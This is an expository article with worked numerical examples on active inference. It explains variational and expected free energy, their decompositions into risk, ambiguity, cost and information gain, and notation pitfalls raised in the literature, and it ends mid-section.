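# Expected free energy: how it is built from predictions and preferences, and how it differs from variational free energy

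## Surprisal, evidence and variational free energy

Expected free energy is a score for plans of action. It belongs to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as probabilistic inference. Lower scores are better, and a plan scores low when the agent can expect it to bring about outcomes the agent prefers and to teach the agent something. Researchers have used the score to simulate human choices and eye movements, model psychiatric disorders and control artificial agents. Its name and much of its algebra come from variational free energy, an older quantity that statisticians and machine-learning researchers use for approximate Bayesian inference. Writers on active inference often present expected free energy as variational free energy extended to the future, but Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*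 Either way, variational free energy needs explaining first, and that takes only a few ideas from probability.

### A model and its probabilities

An agent rarely sees the very thing it needs to know about. Lyons and Gottfried (2026), in *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, describe a taster with an unidentified glass of Chablis. Whether the vintage was cool or warm is the hidden state, s, which the taster cannot observe. What reaches the taster is an aroma, lemon perhaps or ripe pineapple, and this is the outcome, o. A generative model ties the two together. It is a joint probability distribution over states and the outcomes they produce, and it usually comes in two pieces:

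P(o,s) = P(o|s) P(s)

The prior, P(s), is the probability of each state before the outcome arrives. The likelihood, P(o|s), is the probability of the outcome if the state is s. Lyons and Gottfried add that they are modelling tasters' behaviour, which doesn't require assuming that tasters or their brains literally carry out the calculations, and the mathematics is the same whether or not they do.

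A reader can check a smaller case by hand. An agent is in one of two equally likely contexts and will observe one of two outcomes, "good" or "bad". The good outcome has probability 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second. Suppose the outcome is good.

The evidence is the total probability that the model gives to this outcome, summed over the hidden states:

P(o) = Σₛ P(o|s) P(s) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

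The probability of the data is called the evidence because, when several models compete, the data support whichever model made them most probable. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the evidence, −ln P(o), which is 0.693 nats here (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). An outcome that the model makes certain has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the outcome becomes less probable. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the outcome, so the same event can have a high surprisal for one agent and a low one for another.

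The posterior is the probability of each state once the outcome is known, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(s|o) = P(o,s) / P(o)

After one good outcome, the agent should assign a probability of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 to the first context and 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 to the second.

Two further measures apply to whole distributions. Entropy is average surprisal, H[p] = −Σₓ p(x) ln p(x), and it measures how spread out a distribution is. The even prior over two contexts has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the most that two possibilities allow. The posterior (0.9, 0.1) has 0.325, and complete certainty has none. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

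KL[q ‖ p] = Σₓ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on their order, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368 nats, and in reverse it is 0.511 nats.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the active inference literature uses P(o) for both the evidence and the agent's preferences over outcomes. The two are generally unequal. The evidence changes as the agent learns about its situation, while preferences usually stay the same. Confusing them causes problems later, so here P(o) always means the evidence and C(o) means the preferences.

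### From surprisal to free energy

Bayes' rule is easy to compute with two contexts, but in larger problems the sum inside the evidence becomes difficult. A hidden state made of thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible values, and the sum needs a term for each one. Variational inference avoids this sum by searching for an approximate posterior.

Take any belief q(s) that spreads its probability over the possible states. It can be a poor one. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(s), which changes nothing:

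−ln P(o) = −ln Σₛ q(s) [P(o,s) / q(s)]

The sum is now an average, weighted by q, of the ratio in brackets. Next comes Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends upwards, as −ln does, the height of the curve at an average is never greater than the average of its heights. Moving −ln inside the average can therefore raise the result or leave it alone, but cannot lower it:

−ln P(o) ≤ Σₛ q(s) ln [q(s) / P(o,s)] = F(q,o)

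The quantity on the right is the variational free energy, F, which Millidge and colleagues derive in this way. Computing F requires a belief, an outcome and the model's joint probabilities, but not the evidence or the posterior, which were too hard to compute. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the negative of F, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and maximise it.

### Three forms of one quantity

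Splitting the joint probability P(o,s) in different ways rewrites F without changing its value. If one splits it into posterior and evidence, P(s|o) P(o), the result is surprisal plus a gap:

F = −ln P(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ P(s|o)]

Since a KL divergence is never negative, F is never below the surprisal, and it equals the surprisal only when the belief q is the exact posterior. The surprisal does not depend on q, so any change of belief that lowers F must reduce the divergence between q and the posterior by the same number of nats. An agent can therefore move its belief closer to the posterior without knowing what the posterior is or how far away it is.

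"Right" here means only that the beliefs match the posterior the model implies. If the model is bad, that posterior will be bad too, and minimizing F will still move beliefs toward it. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) treats F as one of many conceivable error measures that share the same minimum. If the search can reach the exact posterior, the choice of measure doesn't affect where it ends. In practice the choice can matter, because the search is kept manageable by allowing only simple kinds of belief, which often exclude the exact posterior.

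In *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, Hinton and Zemel trained a network whose hidden code consisted of one choice from each of four groups of six units, which gives 1,296 possible codes for an image. They treated the four choices as independent, so they had to work out only 24 probabilities. The true posterior does not have this independence, so their F overestimates the minimum, but it is still a valid bound and the network can learn by lowering it. The standard method revises one independent piece of the belief at a time, and each revision lowers F or leaves it unchanged. Kenny (2026) cautions in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that this process may still settle in a local minimum, so the starting point matters.

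Splitting the joint probability into likelihood and prior, P(o|s) P(s), gives complexity minus accuracy:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σₛ q(s) ln P(o|s)

Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is the log probability of the outcome given each state, averaged over the agent's current beliefs about the states. With discrete outcomes this average is never positive, so subtracting it adds a nonnegative amount, which is easier to call inaccuracy. (Kenny calls this amount "accuracy", although it is an average error.) Lyons and Gottfried use the Chablis to show the trade-off. A taster who expects a cool vintage and then smells ripe pineapple can revise the belief slightly, which keeps complexity low but leaves the pineapple unexplained. Or the taster can decide the vintage was warm, accepting more complexity for a better explanation. How far to revise the belief depends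 on how firm it was at first and how strongly pineapple indicates a warm year.

The two splits agree because the prior, likelihood, posterior and evidence all come from a single distribution, P(o,s). Champion and colleagues stress that Bayes' rule does not hold between terms from different distributions. This matters for expected free energy because its derivations mix terms from several distributions.

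Leaving the joint probability whole gives the last form, expected energy minus entropy:

F = Σₛ q(s) [−ln P(o,s)] − H[q]

Here the energy of a state is −ln P(o,s), which is low for states that are probable and fit the outcome. Minimizing energy alone would put all belief on the single lowest-energy state, but the entropy term favors spreading belief over several states. Hinton and Zemel justify this term by considering a sender who must communicate an input to a receiver using one of several codes. The energy of a code is the number of bits needed to send the input with it. If two codes need the same number of bits, the sender can pick between them at random, and that random choice can carry one bit of another message. F is the average number of bits sent minus the bits recovered through these choices. It is lowest when the sender chooses codes with their posterior probabilities.

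This last form gives variational free energy its name. In nineteenth-century thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy, energy minus temperature times entropy, measured the most work one could extract from a system at constant temperature and volume. Gottwald and Braun credit the introduction of variational Bayesian inference to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, and the link to Helmholtz's ideas about perception to the "Helmholtz machine" of Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel in 1995, a neural network that learns by lowering F. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, drew on that work in 2005 to interpret responses of the cortex, and the idea grew into the free energy principle. As *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) recounts, the 2006 version starts from the requirement that an organism keep the entropy of its states low. Entropy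 is average surprisal and F is an upper bound on surprisal, so keeping F low helps meet this requirement. Active inference extends the principle to action. Kenny complains that Friston's early writings often conflate thermodynamic and variational free energy and that this has confused many readers. Variational free energy is a number computed from probabilities and involves no heat or work.

### The example worked through

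After the good outcome, the surprisal is 0.693 nats whatever the agent believes, but F depends on the belief. The table covers four candidate beliefs, each written as the probabilities of the first and second contexts. Figures are rounded to three decimals.

| Belief q | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F | Gap to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), unrevised | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.082 | 0.765 | 0.847 | 0.154 |
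| (0.9, 0.1), exact posterior | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0), certainty | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.799 | 0.105 |

An agent that ignores the outcome keeps the belief (0.5, 0.5). Its complexity is zero because the belief hasn't moved, so F is all inaccuracy, which is half of −ln 0.9 plus half of −ln 0.1, or 1.204. Moving to (0.7, 0.3) adds very little complexity and removes more than a third of the inaccuracy. At the exact posterior, F reaches its minimum, the surprisal of 0.693, of which 0.368 is complexity and 0.325 is inaccuracy.

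The last row assigns probability 1 to the first context. This belief explains the good outcome better than the posterior does, with an inaccuracy of only 0.105, but its F is higher because the increase in complexity is larger than the gain in accuracy. One good outcome is decent evidence for the first context but doesn't prove that this is the first context.

The energy form gives the same totals. For the unrevised belief, expected energy is 1.897 and entropy 0.693, which leaves 1.204. For the posterior the figures are 1.018 and 0.325, which leaves 0.693. (The entropy of the posterior matches its inaccuracy only because the example is symmetrical. In general the two differ.)

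### Why F cannot rank plans

Every line of that table assumes that the outcome was good. F depends on both a belief and an outcome, so it has no value without an outcome. Kenny defines F as the KL divergence of a joint distribution over states and outcomes from the model, where the joint distribution puts all its probability on the observed outcome. The belief (0.9, 0.1) has an F of 0.693 after a good outcome and 2.451 after a bad one. An agent that is still choosing between plans hasn't seen the outcome yet. Kenny remarks that the agent could assign a variational free energy to an action if it knew the sensory consequences in advance, but it doesn't.

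In the older, continuous-time versions of active inference, which Millidge and colleagues describe, the agent acts to reduce F directly. Its movements change what it senses, and with the belief held fixed, this can reduce only the inaccuracy part of F. The agent therefore brings its sensations into line with its expectations. This rule lets the agent adjust to input as it arrives, but gives it no way to compare two courses of action whose results lie several steps ahead.

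A second obstacle would remain even if the agent could see the future. In the example, the bad outcome also has a probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is also 0.693, and an agent that revises its belief correctly ends with the same F after either outcome. F cannot favour the good outcome over the bad one unless the agent's preferences are first built into the model's probabilities. Expected free energy deals with both obstacles by averaging over the outcomes that a plan is predicted to produce and scoring them against a distribution of preferences.

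## How expected free energy scores a plan

Karl Friston and co-workers introduced the score in a 2015 paper, *Active inference and epistemic value*. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues restated its equation in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) and applied it to rats that pause at a fork in a maze and look both ways before choosing. Both papers give each plan a value, and higher is better. Expected free energy, G, is this value with its sign reversed, so the best plan has the lowest G.

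The calculation starts from the agent's current beliefs and ends with a probability for each plan it could follow. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent in the two-context example makes a single choice between two options, so each plan is one action. Option A yields "good" with probability 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second, like the source of outcomes in the previous section. Option B yields "good" with probability 0.6 in both. The agent thinks the contexts are equally likely and prefers the good outcome.

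### Predicting what a plan will bring

The calculation starts from the agent's current belief about the hidden state, here (0.5, 0.5). The agent uses its model of how actions change the world to predict the probability of each state under plan π, written Q(s|π). If the plan has several actions, the agent repeats this step for each one. Neither option changes the context, so the predicted probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.5.

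This literature mostly uses partially observable Markov decision processes, in which actions change the state but not the likelihood P(o|s). Options A and B seem to break that rule because they give different outcomes in the same context. They fit the rule if the state includes the chosen option as well as the context, much as a rat's state includes its own position as well as the location of the food. Choosing A then puts the agent in "A, first context" or "A, second context". The agent knows which option it took, so it is still unsure only about the context.

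The likelihood then turns predicted states into predicted outcomes:

Q(o|π) = Σₛ P(o|s) Q(s|π)

The good outcome has probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B. Active inference papers often need the joint distribution of states and outcomes, Q(o,s|π) = P(o|s) Q(s|π). *Generalised free energy and active inference* introduces it as the distribution to average over, since the agent has not yet seen the outcomes.

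The joint distribution also determines what the agent would believe after each possible outcome. Bayes' rule gives this belief, Q(s|o,π), which the sources often shorten to Q(s|o). If the agent takes A, its belief will move to (0.9, 0.1) if it sees "good" and to (0.1, 0.9) if it sees "bad". If it takes B, its belief will stay at (0.5, 0.5) whatever it sees.

### Preferences written as probabilities

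The agent's preferences enter through the distribution C(o), which gives high probability to outcomes the agent would like. Here C(good) = 0.8 and C(bad) = 0.2. These numbers are not forecasts. Under A the agent expects "good" half the time, but C(good) stays at 0.8. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes the preferences as a kind of optimism bias, in which the agent's model gives higher probability to the sensations it prefers.

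It may seem odd to write a wish as a probability, but the logarithm turns it back into something familiar. Suppose each outcome has a utility, u(o), a number that is higher the more the agent wants it. Then one can build the preference distribution by exponentiating the utilities and dividing by their total:

C(o) = exp u(o) / Σ exp u(o′)

Taking logarithms shows that ln C(o) equals u(o) minus a constant. The constant is the same for every outcome and plan, so it can't affect which plan scores best. In the example, the utility of "good" exceeds that of "bad" by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 ≈ 1.386.

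*Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* sets preferences this way for an agent that moves its gaze around a scene and then says what kind of scene it is. Being told it is right has a utility of 2, being told it is wrong has −4, and each visual cue has 0. The agent therefore "expects" to be told it is right about 7.4 times as often as it expects any one cue (e² ≈ 7.4), and about 400 times as often as it expects to be told it is wrong.

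Doubling every utility never changes a choice in expected utility theory, but it can here, because G combines utilities with information, which is measured in nats. Doubling the utilities makes the agent give outcomes twice as much weight relative to learning.

The designer of an agent has to choose its preferences, C, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much that choice matters in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Their agents crossed a three-by-three grid from top left to bottom right. The agents could see where they were, so preferences over states and over outcomes were equivalent, but they had to learn where each move would take them. Some agents had a "hard" goal, with nearly all the preference on one square. Others had a "soft" goal, with the preference spread according to distance from the target. Half of the designs also gave a separate preference distribution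 for each time step, which marked out a path. With hard goals and a marked path, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without the path, agents learned more slowly and kept making mistakes, but they learned more about the grid and discovered all six shortest routes. Much of an agent's apparent planning skill can therefore come from the designer's choice of preferences.

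### The definition of G

The score compares the agent's beliefs about states with a joint distribution that includes its preferences:

G(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln C(o,s)], where C(o,s) = C(o) Q(s|o,π)

The sum runs over every pair of outcome and state. The formula closely resembles variational free energy, F = Σₛ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln P(o,s)], but G averages over outcomes as well as states and has preferences where F has the evidence. Millidge and colleagues call C(o,s) a biased generative model. In this model, outcomes occur in the proportions the agent would like, and the agent draws the usual conclusions from them.

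For option A, the four terms of the sum are these:

| Outcome | Context | Q(o,s given A) | C(o,s) | ln Q(s given A) − ln C(o,s) | Contribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | first | 0.45 | 0.72 | −0.365 | −0.164 |
| good | second | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.833 | 0.092 |
| bad | first | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.219 | 0.161 |
| bad | second | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.022 | 0.460 |

The contributions add up to 0.548 before rounding. The biased model gives the first context a total probability of 0.74, although the agent believes it is 0.5. The preference for good outcomes makes the favourable context more probable under C(o,s). This is harmless as long as the agent uses C(o,s) only for scoring and keeps its actual beliefs in Q.

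The double use of P that Champion and colleagues point out can hide that distinction. For example, *Unveiling the Aha! moment* writes the second term as ln p(o,s|π). In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) more carefully write preferences as P(o|c), where c stands for the settings that determine the agent's preferences. They use C(o) for the cost, −ln P(o|c), so their C is the negative logarithm of the C used here.

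### Expected cost minus information gain

The definition is easier to understand after a little rearranging. Putting C(o) Q(s|o,π) in place of C(o,s) and splitting the logarithm gives

G(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln C(o) − ln Q(s|o,π)]

The middle term doesn't involve the state, so it needs only the predicted outcomes. The other two terms belong together, because they compare the belief before the outcome with the belief after it. Grouping them gives

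G(π) = −Σₒ Q(o|π) ln C(o) − Σₒ Q(o|π) KL[Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π)]

The first sum is the expected cost. The cost of an outcome with preference probability C(o) is −ln C(o), which is 0.223 nats for "good" and 1.609 for "bad", and the agent weights each cost by the outcome's predicted probability. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.223 + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.916 for A and 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 1.609 = 0.778 for B. An agent that cared only about expected cost would choose B because it has the better chance of a good outcome.

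The second sum is the information gain, the average amount by which the outcome should move the agent's belief about the hidden state. Option A would move the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). The KL divergence is 0.368 in both cases, so the average is also 0.368. Option B would leave the belief unchanged, because "good" is equally likely in both contexts. Subtracting the information gain gives 0.916 − 0.368 = 0.548 for A and 0.778 − 0 = 0.778 for B. A has the lower score, so it is the better option under G.

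Pezzulo and colleagues call the two parts extrinsic value and epistemic value, and reverse their signs so that higher values are better. Their simulated rat can pause at the fork and consult its memory of earlier trials, which delays the food but may reveal which arm holds it. The rat did this in the early trials, stopped once it had learned where the food was, and started again when the experimenters moved the reward. The researchers did not have to write a rule for when to stop consulting memory, because information gain depends on the current belief, and a rat that already knows where the food is has little left to learn.

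Millidge and colleagues write this decomposition with "approximately equal" signs. The equality is exact if Q(s|o,π) is the true posterior of the agent's predictive model, as it is in this example. In larger problems the agent only approximates that posterior, so the information gain is approximate too.

### Risk plus ambiguity

The same number has another reading, which much of the recent literature prefers. Bayes' rule says that learning the outcome changes the probability of a state by the same factor as learning the state changes the probability of the outcome:

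Q(s|o,π) / Q(s|π) = P(o|s) / Q(o|π)

All four of these probabilities come from the single distribution Q(o,s|π), so the warning of Champion and colleagues about mixing distributions doesn't apply. Using the right-hand side in place of the left turns the definition into

G(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(o|π) − ln C(o) − ln P(o|s)]

and grouping the first two terms gives

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + Σₛ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]

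The first part, risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. It is zero only if the plan would produce "good" exactly 80 percent of the time. A's even split between good and bad is further from (0.8, 0.2) than B's (0.6, 0.4), so A has a risk of 0.223 and B only 0.105. The second part, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. In either context, A gives one outcome nine times out of ten, so its ambiguity is 0.325. B is close to a coin toss in both, so its ambiguity is 0.673. Risk and ambiguity add up to 0.548 for A and 0.778 for B, as before.

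Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, use this form to simulate monkeys planning a sequence of joystick movements, with the preferences concentrated on the goal location. The form is practical to compute because it needs only the likelihoods, the predicted states and the preferences, not a posterior for each imagined outcome. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the whole computation for one time step in a single line of matrix algebra.

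Risk is not expected cost under another name, though, and ambiguity isn't missing information gain. The two decompositions differ by the entropy of the predicted outcomes, H[Q(o|π)]:

expected cost = risk + H[Q(o|π)]

information gain = H[Q(o|π)] − ambiguity

Under A, the entropy of the predicted outcomes is 0.693. Adding the risk of 0.223 gives the expected cost of 0.916, and subtracting the ambiguity of 0.325 from the entropy gives the information gain of 0.368. The entropy cancels when expected cost minus information gain is rewritten as risk plus ambiguity, so G is the same either way. A third option that gave "good" every time in both contexts would have no ambiguity, but the agent would learn nothing from it. Low ambiguity means that each state reliably leads to a particular outcome, but the agent learns nothing unless different states lead to different outcomes.

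### The two options side by side

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "good" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Expected cost | 0.916 | 0.778 |
| Information gain | 0.368 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| G | 0.548 | 0.778 |
| Probability of choosing the plan | 0.56 | 0.44 |

B is ahead by 0.139 on expected cost and A is ahead by 0.368 on information, so A wins by 0.229. This result depends on how strongly the agent prefers the good outcome. B is ten percentage points more likely to produce "good", so its advantage in expected cost is always a tenth of the difference in utility. With C(good) at 0.8, that difference is 1.386. It would have to exceed 3.68, which means a C(good) above about 0.975, for B to win. An agent could therefore prefer the good outcome by 30 to 1 and still choose A, which is less likely to produce it. G also counts the full value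 of the information from A even if the agent will never choose again, so it is debatable whether A is the sensible choice.

### When the model itself is uncertain

This calculation assumed that the agent knew the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 and was unsure only about the context. Often an agent has to learn such numbers, too. Friston and colleagues therefore subtract a further term, the information that a plan should provide about the model's parameters:

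G(π) = expected cost − information gain about states − information gain about parameters

Salience is the information gain about states, and novelty is the information gain about parameters. The version with risk and ambiguity also subtracts the novelty term. Torresan and colleagues use separate novelty terms for the link between states and outcomes and for the effects of actions.

In many of these models, the agent represents its uncertainty about a probability by keeping counts of what it has seen. Suppose an option has a fixed but unknown chance of a good outcome, and the agent starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally credible. It expects to learn 0.193 nats about that chance from its first try. After nine good and nine bad outcomes, it expects to learn only 0.024 nats from the next. The agent's best guess is 0.5 at both points, so the difference comes entirely from how much it has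 already seen. This effect leads an agent to try untried options and then lose interest in them.

Friston and colleagues also add a term for information gain about the structure of the model. Their simulated player can see a ball's color only by looking at it, and has to work out the rule that makes an answer correct. The extra term favors looking where the competing rules make different predictions, because what the player sees there can help tell the rules apart.

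### From scores to choices

G gives each plan a number, and the softmax function turns the numbers into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

For A, exp(−0.548) is 0.578, and for B, exp(−0.778) is 0.459. Dividing each by their total of 1.037 gives probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44. These probabilities depend only on differences in G. Millidge and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which read literally would favor the worst plans.

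A lead of 0.229 nats is a weak preference, and an agent that sampled its plan from these probabilities would choose B 44 percent of the time. Most versions include a precision, γ, that multiplies G inside the exponent, and raising it makes the agent more decisive. The probability of A would be 0.71 with γ at 4 and 0.91 with γ at 10, while at zero the two plans would be equally likely. Da Costa and colleagues relate precision to the firing of dopamine neurons, which in their account signals confidence in the plan.

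Donnarumma and colleagues use a fuller formula, with two more terms in the exponent:

Q(π) = softmax(ln E(π) − γ G(π) − F(π))

E(π) is a habit, the probability a plan has before the agent considers what it would achieve. Habits can easily outweigh a small difference in G. If the agent in the example were used to taking B, with E at 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, and γ at 1, the probability of A would fall to 0.46. F(π) is the variational free energy of the outcomes so far, assuming the agent has been following plan π. A plan that accounts badly for those outcomes loses probability, however low its G. At the first decision, the agent has observed nothing yet, so F is the same for A and B and does not affect the choice.

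An agent with long plans still has to pick its next action. Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action, and choose the action with the largest total. Torresan and colleagues found that this can work even when an agent ranks some plans wrongly. Their agents had 256 possible plans of four moves, only six of which led to the goal. Some agents gave certain failing plans higher probabilities than some successful ones. But the successful plans all began with a move right or down, and together they gave those moves enough probability that the agents usually chose one of them.

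### Plans that last more than one step

For a plan with several steps, the usual method is to calculate G at each future step and add up the results. The agent carries out the first action, sees what happens, updates its belief and scores the plans again. In the example, suppose the agent takes A, sees "good" and then has another choice in the same context. Its belief is now (0.9, 0.1). Its preferences have not changed, but A's expected cost has dropped to 0.473 and its information gain to 0.146, so its G is 0.326. B's G is still 0.778, and the softmax now gives A a probability of 0.61. If the outcome had been "bad", A's G would have risen to 1.214, and B would have become the better plan.

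Adding up the scores of individual steps overstates the information gained from repeated observations of the same thing. Millidge and colleagues observe that the standard derivation treats time steps as independent. It therefore scores each step as though the agent had learned nothing from earlier ones. Take the plan "A, then A again", scored before the first choice. The formula gives an information gain of 0.368 nats at each step, or 0.736 in total. But the agent began with only 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the context, so it can't learn that much. The true gain is 0.514 nats, because the second outcome partly repeats information from the first.

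The other weakness is that some plans get no score. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that G, in its standard form, scores only fixed sequences of actions, so it leaves out plans in which later actions depend on what the agent sees. For example, it scores "A, then A" and "A, then B", but not "Try A, and stay with it only if the outcome is good", which is what most people would do. An agent that scores the plans again after each outcome can change course later, but its first choice doesn't take that into account.

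## Preferences over outcomes and preferences over hidden states

The agent in the running example wants a particular outcome, "good". It might instead want to be in a particular context, whatever it observes there. A patient can want a negative test result and also want to be healthy, but a faulty test can give a negative result to a patient who is ill. Many papers on active inference give the agent preferences over hidden states, C(s), instead of outcomes, C(o). The resulting score is different but has the same name, and writers often treat the two as interchangeable.

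### Four formulas under one name

Champion and colleagues collected four formulas for expected free energy from the literature and asked whether a single definition could yield them all. They build each formula from two distributions. The forecast distribution is the agent's prediction of future states and outcomes under a plan, the Q(o,s|π) of the previous section. The target distribution describes the states and outcomes the agent wants:

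T(o,s) = P(o|s) C(s)

The agent has preferences over states and accepts whatever outcomes each state produces. Summing over states gives its preferences over outcomes: C(o) = Σₛ P(o|s) C(s).

Two of the four formulas use the preferences over states:

- Risk over states plus ambiguity: KL[Q(s|π) ‖ C(s)] + Σₛ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]
- Expected energy minus entropy: −Σ Q(o,s|π) ln T(o,s) − H[Q(s|π)]

The other two, the decompositions from the previous section, use preferences over outcomes. One is risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, and the other is expected cost minus information gain.

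The energy formula has the same structure as the third form of variational free energy, with the target in place of the model. Champion and colleagues interpret its entropy term as encouraging the agent to keep its options open, because a plan scores better if it could lead to many different states.

To compare the four on option A, the agent needs preferences over the two contexts. Let C(s) be 0.875 for the first context and 0.125 for the second. These values imply the same preference for "good" used throughout the example, because 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8.

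| Formula | First part | Second part | G for option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | 0.413 | 0.325 | 0.738 |
| Expected energy minus entropy | 1.432 | 0.693 | 0.738 |
| Risk over outcomes plus ambiguity | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.548 |
| Expected cost minus information gain | 0.916 | 0.368 | 0.548 |

(The parts in the second row differ by 0.738 before rounding.) The formulas agree in pairs, but the pairs differ by 0.190 nats, even though the agent's beliefs and its 0.8 preference for "good" are the same in every row.

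Both values come from the definition of G in the previous section, with different choices of the joint distribution C(o,s). The earlier choice, C(o) Q(s|o,π), replaces the agent's outcome probabilities with preferences and keeps its posterior. The target P(o|s) C(s) instead replaces the state probabilities with preferences and keeps the likelihood. Both joints give "good" a total probability of 0.8, but the probability of each outcome given the context differs. Under the earlier joint, the probability of "good" in the first context is 97 percent (0.72 out of 0.74), while the real likelihood is 90 percent. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, calls the earlier joint a convention that the theory does not require, and traces the competing definitions to the choice of which factor the preferences replace.

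### Why the state version is never smaller

The proof takes the KL divergence of the whole forecast from the whole target, KL[Q(o,s|π) ‖ T(o,s)], and splits it in two ways.

The forecast and the target are both joint distributions over states and outcomes, so each can be written as a distribution over states times the likelihood of outcomes given states. The logarithm of their ratio is then ln [Q(s|π) / C(s)] + ln [P(o|s) / P(o|s)]. The second term is zero because the forecast and the target share the same likelihood, and the first term averages to the risk over states.

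Now split each joint into an outcome and a state given that outcome. The logarithm becomes ln [Q(o|π) / C(o)] + ln [Q(s|o,π) / T(s|o)]. The first part averages to the risk over outcomes, and the second to an expected KL divergence between two posteriors. Since both splits describe the same quantity,

KL[Q(s|π) ‖ C(s)] = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + Σₒ Q(o|π) KL[Q(s|o,π) ‖ T(s|o)]

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. Adding the ambiguity to both sides shows that the state version of G is never smaller than the outcome version. Kenny derives the same inequality, and *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* presents G as greater than or equal to the outcome expression.

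The posterior Q(s|o,π) is what the agent will believe about the context after seeing the outcome. The target posterior T(s|o) is what it would believe if it had started with its preferred probabilities for the two contexts, 0.875 and 0.125, instead of its actual 0.5 and 0.5. After a good outcome, the agent gives the first context a probability of 0.9 and the target gives it 0.984, a divergence of 0.105 nats. After a bad outcome, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4375, and the divergence is 0.275 nats. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the average divergence is 0.190 nats, which is the gap in the table.

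The gap is zero when the plan is predicted to produce states in the preferred proportions, or when each outcome reveals the state with certainty. The second condition held for the grid agents of Torresan and colleagues, which could see where they were, so it made no difference whether their preferences were over outcomes or hidden states.

Da Costa and colleagues also write out this equation, with a further term for the model's parameters. They define G with preferences over states, but recommend the outcome version when the model is unknown or its set of states is still growing. To get from one to the other, they assume that the extra term, which they describe as the divergence between the predicted posterior and the true one, is approximately zero. Better inference doesn't bring the two posteriors together, because the "true" posterior in their equation takes the preferred distribution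 over states as its prior. In the example, the agent's inference is exact, and the term they drop is nearly half of the risk over states.

### One letter for two distributions

The notation makes this problem harder to notice. Da Costa and colleagues write P(o) for the agent's preferences and also call the average of ln P(o) the expected log evidence. *EcoNet* (2025), a paper on planning household energy use, starts from a model with the term p(o|π) and states explicitly that it "has been replaced with" p(o|C), where C holds the preferences. Without such a notice, a reader who sees P(o) used in both ways may treat two distributions as one when applying the rules of probability.

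In Bayes' rule, the denominator P(o) has to be the sum, over all states, of the joint distribution in the numerator, or the posterior won't add up to 1. For a bad outcome under option A, that sum is 0.5. Replacing it with the preference for "bad", 0.2, gives 0.25 and 2.25 for the two contexts, and 2.25 can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

The opposite mistake, reading the preference term as a prediction, is harder to spot because it gives plausible numbers. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) writes pragmatic value as the average of ln p(o|π), which looks like the model's prediction under the plan. If p(o|π) were that prediction, the expected cost would equal the entropy of the predicted outcomes, the risk would be zero, and G would reduce to ambiguity, which is 0.325 for option A and 0.673 for option B. An agent that scored plans this way would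 have no goals. The system's experiments avoid this by computing the term from a separate list of preferences.

Champion and colleagues also object that derivations often move terms freely between the generative model and the approximate posterior, which are different distributions. The model covers states and outcomes, while the approximate posterior covers only states and treats the outcomes as given. To fix this, they use the forecast distribution, explicitly assuming that it takes its likelihood and transitions from the model and its starting belief from the approximate posterior. Every use of Bayes' rule about the future then stays inside one distribution.

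### The price of a single definition

With the two distributions in place, Champion and colleagues tried two root definitions, meaning formulas from which the others should follow.

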